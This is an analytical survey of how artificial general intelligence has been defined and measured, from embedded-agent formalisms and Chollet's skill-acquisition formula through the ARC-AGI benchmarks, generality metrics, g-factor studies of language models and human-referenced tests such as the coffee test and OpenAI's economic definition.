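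### When the environment computes the agent

Russell and Subramanian's program still runs on its own machine, which nothing else can alter. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in stages. At first, the agent chooses an action and its own next program at each step, within fixed limits on time and memory. Then the environment can also replace that program, as when a technician updates a robot's software. Finally, the agent has no separate computer, and the environment carries out the agent's computations, as physics does for a brain.

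Actions and observations then drop out of the formula, because anything that passes between agent and world is a change in memory that they share. The symbol π_t now stands for the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The probability that the environment produces those contents, given everything before, is ρ (rho). A utility function u gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and the weights w_t, which add up to 1, determine how much each step counts. The value of a history is:

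V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) × [w_t × u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]

The sum runs over all possible contents π_t. The most intelligent agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value among those no longer than a set number of bits. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring think of the limit as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to the first step, since the environment may later make the agent longer or shorter.

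They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. Suppose that three steps count equally and an unprotected heart has a 50% chance of surviving each. A passive patch scores (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) / 3, or about 0.29. A patch that spends the first step building a rough shield, which raises the chance to 90% for each of the other two, scores (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405) / 3, or about 0.45. A patch that spends all three steps planning a perfect shield scores the same as the passive one. The formula needs no separate deadline because gliders can destroy the heart while the agent is still planning.

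A major drawback of this realism is that the agent no longer has a fixed boundary. After the first step, it may mix with its surroundings, and its heart may drift to other cells. The later π_t are then just a window on whatever part of the world the utility function refers to. Another drawback is that there is no fixed policy to score. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, and the programmers are part of the environment too.

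The score also becomes harder to interpret. A heart in a quiet corner of the grid survives whatever the agent does, and a program that people like enough to repair may outlast a much cleverer one. Comparing programs that start in the same place removes the luck of location but not the luck of being liked. Calculating the score would require ρ, a probability model of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. No agent can be best in every environment, even in the long run, because an environment that contains the agent's code can give that agent no reward and reward every other agent at every step.

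Orseau and Ring accept that their framework may be a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations. But they consider it essential for AGI that agents can die. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the framework seems to capture every problem of being embedded in a world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They seem right about its use as a measure of intelligence. The formula describes a real agent's situation better than the alternatives do, but it gives almost no help in telling which of two agents is more intelligent.

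It also leaves a designer with the problem of self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid this by ranking whole programs from outside, so the best one handles self-reference as well as its environment requires. An engineer who wants an agent to reason about its own future versions can't avoid it so easily. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a result by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In one model based on formal logic, a naive design lets an agent put off an important task forever, because each version can reason that a later version will do it.

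### Bennett's argument about the interpreter

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the world for realism. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that no objective score is possible unless the agent is part of the world. He calls a program f1, the interpreter that runs it f2, and the world f3. A program does nothing until something runs it, so its behaviour is f2(f1). Success depends on what that behaviour does in the world, so the result is f3(f2(f1)). A different interpreter can change the result while the program stays the same, so nobody can say how well f1 performs without specifying what runs it.

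If a mechanic swaps the wires to a robot's left and right wheels, the program that steered it best will now drive it into walls, and one that always confused left and right will do well. Bennett calls the idea that software has an intelligence of its own "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the pineal gland connected an immaterial mind to the body.

The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion applies to fewer definitions than it seems to. It does not apply to bounded optimality, because V(l, M, E) already includes the program, the machine and the environment. It applies less directly to Legg and Hutter than Bennett suggests, because they score a policy, which is already behaviour. The machine in their formula sets the weights of environments and does not run the agent. Bennett admits that the comparison involves "significant abuse of notation". Still, a policy's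 actions have no effect without a body, so the same policy may succeed in one robot and fail in another.

Bennett calls such scores "subjective", which also seems too strong. Anyone who knows which interpreter was used can measure the score, just as anyone can measure a car's top speed on a given road. In practice, many interpreters are also interchangeable. A chess program that searches to a fixed depth, for example, plays the same moves on two brands of laptop.

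Bennett's alternative describes mind, body and world together. It starts with the set of possible states of the world and defines a fact as the set of states in which it holds. A body can register or bring about only some facts, which make up its vocabulary. A statement is any set of these facts that can all hold at once. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete statements, and correct outputs, which complete them. A policy is also a statement, and it is correct if, among all completions of the inputs, those that contain the policy are exactly the correct outputs.

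Many policies may be correct for the cases seen so far. Bennett prefers the "weakest", meaning the one contained in the most statements. Suppose a robot's vocabulary has four facts: the handle is red, the handle is blue, the robot pushes, and the robot pulls. So far every handle has been red and every door has opened with a push, so "the handle is red and the robot pushes" and "the robot pushes" are both correct policies. The first is contained only in itself, so its weakness is 1. The second is contained in three statements ("push", "red and push", and "blue and push"), so its weakness is 3. The second policy also covers blue handles.

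Bennett measures how much room a task leaves for intelligence by subtracting the number of correct outputs from the weakness of the weakest correct policy, which here gives 3 − 1 = 2. The upper bound on intelligence for a task is the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary that makes this difference largest.

The proof that weaker policies are more likely to work on new tasks assumes that all tasks are equally probable. Bennett argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment favors some goals. But equal weights are also a choice, and they depend on how finely the vocabulary divides the world. If the robot could distinguish two shades of blue, the weakness of "push" would rise from 3 to 4 even though the doors had not changed. Bennett can reply that the body determines the vocabulary, and that the upper bound allows every possible fact. But that bound requires a complete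 list of the world's states, and Bennett concedes that no real system can reach it. The measure replaces an arbitrary reference machine with a list of facts, which is some progress because engineers can at least examine what a robot's sensors distinguish.

Some experimental evidence supports weakness as a guide to learning. Bennett's 2025 survey of AGI reports that, in experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy rather than the simplest raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%. However, binary arithmetic is a small, tidy domain, and a good rule for choosing hypotheses does not by itself define intelligence.

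The same survey defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must be able to set priorities and to plan and carry out useful experiments. Bennett thinks it therefore needs motives of its own, an understanding of cause and effect, and a balance between gathering knowledge and using it. This definition fits a theory in which agents act on the world they are trying to understand, but it is hard to reconcile with Bennett's complaint that human-level performance is an anthropocentric standard. It is also unclear which scientist should be the standard, because Bennett's way of comparing systems cannot rank a field geologist against a theoretical physicist.

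In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its "native environment" in almost every situation it meets there, including very new ones. This definition sets no human benchmark, so an octopus could qualify as easily as a person. Intelligence then depends on the agent's specific form, down to its smallest working parts, and the agent uses it on its own behalf. Minai gives no formula, however, and holds that an agent's real goals may be inaccessible even to the agent, so it would be hard to judge how well the agent was doing. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) also rejects the idea that intelligence is an abstract algorithm. It argues from physics that an agent with finite memory, computing power and bandwidth can't mirror the world, so it has to rely on a compressed model.

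### Universal agents that predict themselves

Others have kept AIXI and tried to make it part of the world it acts in. AIXI is still the usual theoretical upper limit on intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but also notes that rearranging matter takes time and energy.

The most direct change is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its observations, as if one program produced both. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, in perhaps the simplest possible world, where the reward, 0 or 1, always equals the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it actually receives falls to zero, so it never properly learns the rule, although ordinary AIXI does.

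The probabilities in joint AIXI's predictions add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 helps, because joint AIXI then eventually predicts any computable world that has no randomness, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to worlds with randomness is an open problem. The failure may also matter less than it seems, because no program can generate the sequences of actions that cause it, and joint AIXI might never choose them.

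Worlds with several such agents are harder. To be sure of learning the truth, an agent's hypotheses must include the real world. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and a world that contains AIXI is not computable. Adding that world to AIXI's hypotheses does not help, because this creates a different agent, whose hypotheses do not include the world that contains it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The paper's list of possible worlds contains every program that consults the oracle a limited number of times per output. A predictor averages over these worlds, giving simpler ones more weight, and the oracle reports whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above a chosen number. This is circular because the predictor and the oracle's answers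 depend on each other, but the paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists.

Some of the answers may have to be random, as they are for an older device of this kind, the reflective oracle. A program could query the oracle, "Will I output 1 with a probability above one half?", and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong, so the oracle can be consistent only if it chooses between them by the toss of a fair coin.

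Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the predictor's forecasts converge on the true probabilities in every world on the list, including worlds full of agents that use the same predictor. Such agents can therefore predict one another without an endless regress of "I think that you think". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Unlike an ordinary player, an embedded agent cooperates when it plays against an exact copy of itself, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

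An agent that predicts accurately can still behave badly. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps AIXI on one policy by assigning a high probability to permanent zero reward if it deviates. An embedded agent can have a worse version of this problem, because it may treat its own departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs can make any deterministic policy look best to such an agent.

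Meulemans and colleagues' agents are also further from a real machine than Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter. They are part of the world they predict, but they are incomputable and incur no penalty for time spent thinking. They must all consult the same oracle. How an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure remains an open question. A neural network might approximate the predictor, but the proofs require the real world to be among the predictor's hypotheses, and it probably would not be among the network's. Meulemans and colleagues do not know how much of the benefit such an approximation would keep.

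## Speed of learning and breadth of skill as separate measures

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality judges a program by its results, regardless of how it acquired its skill. A chess program might do well because its programmers wrote in thousands of openings, or because it practised on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that neither kind of success would show intelligence. Developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, and that skill is poor evidence of how the system would cope with anything else.

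Like Wang, Chollet treats skill as evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Wang moved away from scoring achievement, while Chollet still scores it but divides the score by the knowledge and experience that went into the achievement.

### Dividing skill by what went into it

In Chollet's model, a system trains on a task and then writes a "skill program", a frozen set of instructions for that task. An examiner scores the program on situations it has not met before. The intelligence belongs to the system that wrote the program. A training algorithm can therefore be intelligent to some degree, while the chess network it produces is only skilled. The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks T, which Chollet calls the scope, is:

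I = average over T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as having learned the task, and ω is the value somebody places on reaching it. C is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses that bring the system up to θ, so a system that succeeds in half its training runs gets half the credit.

The remaining terms compare amounts of information. Chollet takes the shortest program that performs at level θ and works out where its bits could have come from. The priors, P, are the share of that program the system already contains before training. Experience, E, is the relevant information that arrives during training, divided by the length of the program. It includes only what is new to the system at that moment. If a fact appears ten times, it counts ten times for a learner that needs every repetition, but only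 once for a learner that absorbs it the first time.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the program that can't be derived from the initial system together with the shortest program that gets everything right in training. Chollet's wording describes the share that these do explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is the share relevant to his argument. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, at −0.1, turns out to be true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for surprises takes extra bits, and that a system that only compresses its past will generalise badly.

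Suppose three programs learn to sort parcels for a post office, all three end up always succeeding, and ω and θ are both 1.

| Learner | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Ready-made sorter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner needs three times as much information in total as the quick one, so its score is a third as high. The ready-made sorter needs hardly any training, but its built-in knowledge lowers its score by raising P and by lowering GD, since little remains for the sorter to work out. A customer who just wants parcels sorted might still buy it, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when only a single known task matters.

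Chollet's formula does not reward breadth. It defines a system's scope to include only tasks that the system can learn. If each system were scored on its average over its own scope, one that learned a single task at a rate of 0.6 would beat one that learned a thousand tasks at 0.5. Chollet therefore compares systems only on tasks that all of them can learn, and only up to the same level of skill. For general AI, the tasks should be those that matter to people. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a scale for all possible agents because, he argues, nobody can measure intelligence without first fixing a range of application.

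Chollet's measure also has some of the problems of earlier definitions. The lengths of shortest programs are still incomputable and depend on a reference machine, and ω can be chosen as freely as Goertzel's priors. The measure does not count computing time, although Chollet suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy and risk.

### Puzzles that resist practice

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet designed a test to hold its terms roughly constant. The test, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a hidden rule that turns one grid into another, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver must then draw the correct result for a new grid, cell by cell.

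Three examples give a solver little experience with a puzzle. To control for prior knowledge, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists believe people have from birth: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and he kept 200 of the puzzles private.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests and competitions. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

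ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, so each puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of half a minute. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. Entries have to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics cards and twelve hours, by having several agents write and test candidate programs for each puzzle.

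Chollet had wanted puzzles for which nobody could easily generate practice material. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation believed that this had failed. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating the process millions of times. As evidence, the report cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colours ARC uses for those numbers.

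That slip shows that the model was trained on ARC data, but the puzzles have been on the open web since 2019, so it could have learned the colours from web text. The slip is weak evidence that practice accounts for much of the score.

A hobby project comes closer to what scores well under the formula. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those of ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models score far higher, but nobody knows how much relevant material they were trained on. Vakde argues that ARC is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data, which is what matters under Chollet's definition.

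### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation built 135 games and published only 25, which it made easier than the rest. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

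If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the levels of a five-level game contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total.

This combines speed and breadth again in a single number. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. An agent that plays the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 40%, although it never learned the harder part of the game.

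The scores rose very quickly during 2026:

| Model | Tested | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 did best of the four frontier models the foundation tested at launch. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that no model had reached 100% before.

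The two setups use different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The harnesses differ mainly in memory. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards the model's private reasoning after each action and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The adapted harness keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record grows too long, condenses the older part, a step OpenAI calls "compaction". OpenAI had pressed this point in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

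Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Within the standard harness, "none" (35.2%) also beat "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible notes, which it keeps.

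The Next Web also admits that it spread a misleading comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The standard harness suits comparisons between models, since no model gets special tooling. The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and that ability isn't specific to these games. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too, and now publishes both scores.

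Harnesses written with the games in mind can raise scores sharply. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score was 7.8%. In Chollet's terms, such a harness adds priors, because part of the solution comes from the people who designed it.

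### Whether the games measure what the formula defines

The number of actions taken is a reasonable proxy for experience. In the adapted harness at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Frontier models tend either to miss entirely how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

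About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them solved all of it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who finished. "Humans score 100%" therefore means that people can solve every game between them, but a typical tester, who failed at some, would probably score well below 100%.

ARC-AGI-3's weak point is that it has no term for priors (P) and assumes that everyone starts with core knowledge. Chollet's 2019 rule was that developers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors, which would exclude every frontier model. If one player has practised on a thousand similar games and another on none, and both need 40 actions, ARC-AGI-3 ranks them equal, whereas the formula ranks the beginner far higher.

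The formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, though, and the designers tried hard to make the private games unlike anything a model could have been trained on. If they succeeded, Astra's vast training might contribute little to P, and its score would be good evidence of fast learning. But ARC Prize can't inspect a closed model's training data, so it can't tell how far they succeeded. The same uncertainty affects GD, which nobody has calculated for any of the games.

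Neither the formula nor the score takes computing into account. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the human testers cost roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. This expense doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, but it would under Goertzel's efficient measure or a tight budget.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove it. By September some executives were already calling Astra AGI. The foundation declines to, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of life. It had said the same at the launch, before any model did well, so it did not change its standard after seeing the results. Its reasoning is also sound, because success in one family of games cannot show that a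 machine can learn any skill a human can. But a machine that could not learn these games would not meet the definition, so the result removes one objection to saying that AGI exists.

ARC's designers also choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Each version is therefore useful for locating a weakness, but a low score at launch exaggerates the general gap between people and machines, and closing the gap on one version leaves the next gap unmeasured.

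### How evenly ability holds up as tasks get harder

Goertzel's intellectual breadth measures how evenly an agent's achievement is spread over a list of contexts. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a different approach in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). No agent with limited resources can do everything, so they look for an agent that can do nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is.

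For each difficulty h, they plot ψ(h), the share of tasks at that difficulty which the agent solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Its generality, Γ, depends on how sharply the curve falls:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Γ = 1 / √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

For example, an exam might cover ten subjects, with questions from difficulty 0 to 10. One student answers everything up to difficulty 5 in all ten subjects and nothing beyond it. Another answers every question in five subjects and none in the others. Both have a capability of 5. For the first student, the expression under the root is 2 × 12.5 − 25 = 0, so generality is infinite. For the second, it is 2 × 25 − 25 = 25, so generality is 1/5. A third student, whose success rate falls steadily from 100% on the easiest questions to 0% on the hardest, also has a capability of 5 but a generality of about 0.35.

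Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality in people, other animals and AI systems, and found that some very specialised agents are highly capable while some general ones are not. A generality score is useful only alongside a capability score, because an agent that solves every trivial task and nothing else has perfect generality, much as the automatic reply in Goertzel's office had high breadth.

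The metric's results depend heavily on how difficulty is defined. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. If human failure rates set the scale, machines will look uneven partly because the scale is based on people. A scale based on the amount of computation a task needs would make people look uneven instead. The metric also ignores learning, so a system that came with all its answers built in gets the same curve as one that worked them out. It therefore measures range, which Chollet's formula leaves open, but not learning, which the formula was built to measure.

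### The general factor in people and in language models

Psychologists had been using "general intelligence" in another sense for a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He attributed this to a single underlying ability, g. Researchers today often estimate g by calculating the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation.

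If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For five tests, that share is 52% when r is 0.4, and 20% even when the tests are uncorrelated.

The correlation between scores on different mental tests, summarized as g, describes a group of test-takers and leaves the cause open. Every test may draw on one mental resource. Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Others suggest that separate skills help one another develop. A strong g also does not show that anyone in the group is good at many things, since scores can be correlated even in a class where everyone does badly.

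Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern among language models, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though developers had published fewer than half of the possible scores. Only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among these 19 models, the first component, which Krakauer calls G, accounted for 90% of the differences in scores.

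Much of that is progress over time, since later models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the score expected for a model of that date from each model's actual score. After this adjustment, the average correlation was 0.71 and G's share fell to 77%. The general factor that remains is still stronger than the human one.

The "fall" in the title is the decline over time in the share of differences between models that G accounts for. G accounted for 92% of the differences among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. It accounted for only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived, but that figure comes from a smaller set of four benchmarks. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies starting to specialise after they had all been building bigger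 models with more data.

The samples are too small to support much of this. Krakauer says that four models can't establish a second factor, and none of the tests for one in the earlier data succeeded. The drop from 92% to 77% could also be a result of higher scores. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods, and when models cluster near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are smaller and noisier, which lowers the correlations even without any specialisation.

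Krakauer also reports that after removing G, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the average would be close to −1/4 for any set of models, because removing a component to which five tests contribute about equally forces the remainders to add up to almost zero. The pairs of skills that remain positively correlated are more informative. These are competition mathematics with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

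A larger analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor of about 66%. They preferred to call it "artificial general achievement" because the benchmarks mostly measure what a model has already learned, which is also Chollet's objection. Models trained on much the same text will have correlated scores across many tests, and those correlations can't show how quickly any of the models would learn something the text did not contain.

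## Definitions that measure machines against people

ARC-AGI-3 uses human performance only as a baseline for each game, but most operational definitions of AGI rely on people more heavily. Under these definitions, a machine counts as AGI once it can do a particular thing that people can do, such as hold a conversation, make coffee or earn a living. These definitions avoid Legg and Hutter's incomputable sum, and anyone can understand them. But somebody still has to choose the task, the people and the conditions, and these choices matter as much as the choice of priors does in the formulas.

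### A single task

MIRI's *What is AGI?* lists four tests, ordered from what then seemed easiest to hardest. The first is a version of the Turing test for which Hugh Loebner had offered $100,000. To win, a program would have to interpret sounds and pictures as well as words, and convince half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation that it was human. In the coffee test, a robot goes into an unfamiliar house and works out how to make coffee. In Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and gets a degree. The last is the employment test of Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, which requires programs that could do the jobs people are paid to do.

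Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that the Turing test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and that language models already pass some versions of it. A pass-or-fail test also can't compare systems that are nowhere near passing. Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, suggests scoring such systems against people of different ages, or even against other species.

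The coffee test is based on a remark by Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, who said in 2007 that he didn't expect a robot ever to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams, Arel and colleagues turned the remark into a test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The robot starts at the front door, where it has to knock or ring and explain itself. It must then find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. If it has gone to the wrong door, it has to realise this and respond suitably.

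Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could do all this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They think a robot's builders could hardly cheat, because programming the movements for every kitchen in advance would cost too much. The only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn any similar chore.

That is a guess about engineering costs, and similar guesses have been wrong. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They did allow that chess might have a shortcut, as the wheel is for walking, and Deep Blue's search was arguably one. In the 1960s, driving in traffic might also have looked like proof of AGI, but Google made the task easier by precisely mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. Success at one task is good evidence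 of generality only if the task has no shortcut, and people may not know of a shortcut until a machine uses it.

MIRI's order of difficulty has not held up well either. Language models were taking the bar exam while most robots still had trouble with doorknobs. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* connects this contrast with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines and vice versa. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that a machine that does well on an exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same result could do. A degree would therefore be weaker evidence of ability for a robot than for a human student, especially if the robot had already been trained on the textbooks.

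Nilsson's test is harder to pass with a single trick because it covers so many jobs. MIRI suggests making it exact by listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, but doubts that any one person could pass a long list of these exams. An unusually able person might pass nearly all of them only with a lifetime to train for each. Nilsson's standard is therefore closer to the abilities of a whole workforce than to those of one person.

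### Why the roadmap had no single test

Adams and eleven colleagues developed their article from a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They accepted Nilsson's goal as a practical one, but did not accept any single way of measuring progress toward it.

They started from a list by the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. It has eight characteristics of suitable environments, tasks and agents, including an open and changing world, other agents whose actions matter, and limited computing power. It also has twelve requirements for the system itself. The first, which the group reworded, is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system. Another is that the system should "realize a symbol system". This concerns how a machine works rather than what it can do, so a robot that made perfect coffee without a symbol system would fail the requirement.

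The group then described seven scenarios for testing a system. A program could learn unfamiliar video games from the screen and controls alone, much as in ARC-AGI-3. It could attend a preschool, as a robot or in a virtual world, or work through a primary school's reading curriculum. It could watch a film and retell it in words, or join a high-school class as an avatar on a screen. The other two scenarios are the coffee test and Nilsson's goal, which is at the far end of the map. The map's two axes come from developmental psychology. One is based on Jean Piaget's stages of individual ability, and the other on Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and their culture.

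The group could not choose one test because its members were building their systems in different orders. Researchers in developmental robotics usually want to start with perception and movement and add language later, while those who work with logic often start with language and inference. Any contest has to order or prioritise its tasks, which would favour one camp. Rohrer adds that researchers may also be tempted to promote benchmarks on which their own systems will do well.

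Adams and colleagues listed fourteen areas of competence instead of ordering the tasks. The areas range from perception and memory to emotion and building things. They gave a few example tasks and left the full list to later work. One example tests whether a system can keep track of what other people believe. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

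A long list of tasks encourages what they call the "big switch statement", a bundle of specialised programs with a switch that selects the right one. They argued that many of the tasks require learning, so even the specialised programs would have to learn. As a further safeguard, they recommended broad families of tasks in settings nobody chooses in advance, such as an arbitrary textbook.

They were less careful about measuring progress. They suggested that doing well in 25% of the areas would be interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would be almost there. But learning is only one of the fourteen areas, so a system that could not learn at all might still cover the other thirteen, or 93%, and count as almost an AGI.

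### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter keeps Nilsson's emphasis on work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This has become one of the best-known definitions of AGI, but applying it requires deciding what nearly every word means.

"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 70 cleaners and carers who earn $30,000 each, and 30 office workers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms only the office workers does better than people at 30% of the jobs, but those jobs account for $3 million of the $5.1 million in wages, or 59%. The system is therefore AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

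A system that does office work for almost nothing lowers the market value of that work, so it may no longer outperform people at "most" of what remains valuable. Fixing the list of jobs at some date would solve this, but the list would gradually become outdated. Nilsson, who foresaw part of the problem, asked only whether machines *could* do people's jobs, because he expected many of those jobs to disappear, as buggy-whip making had.

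"Outperform" could mean doing better than the average worker, the best one, or the one an employer would hire. It is also unclear whether price counts. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional, at a thousandth of the cost, may take most of the market without outperforming professionals in quality.

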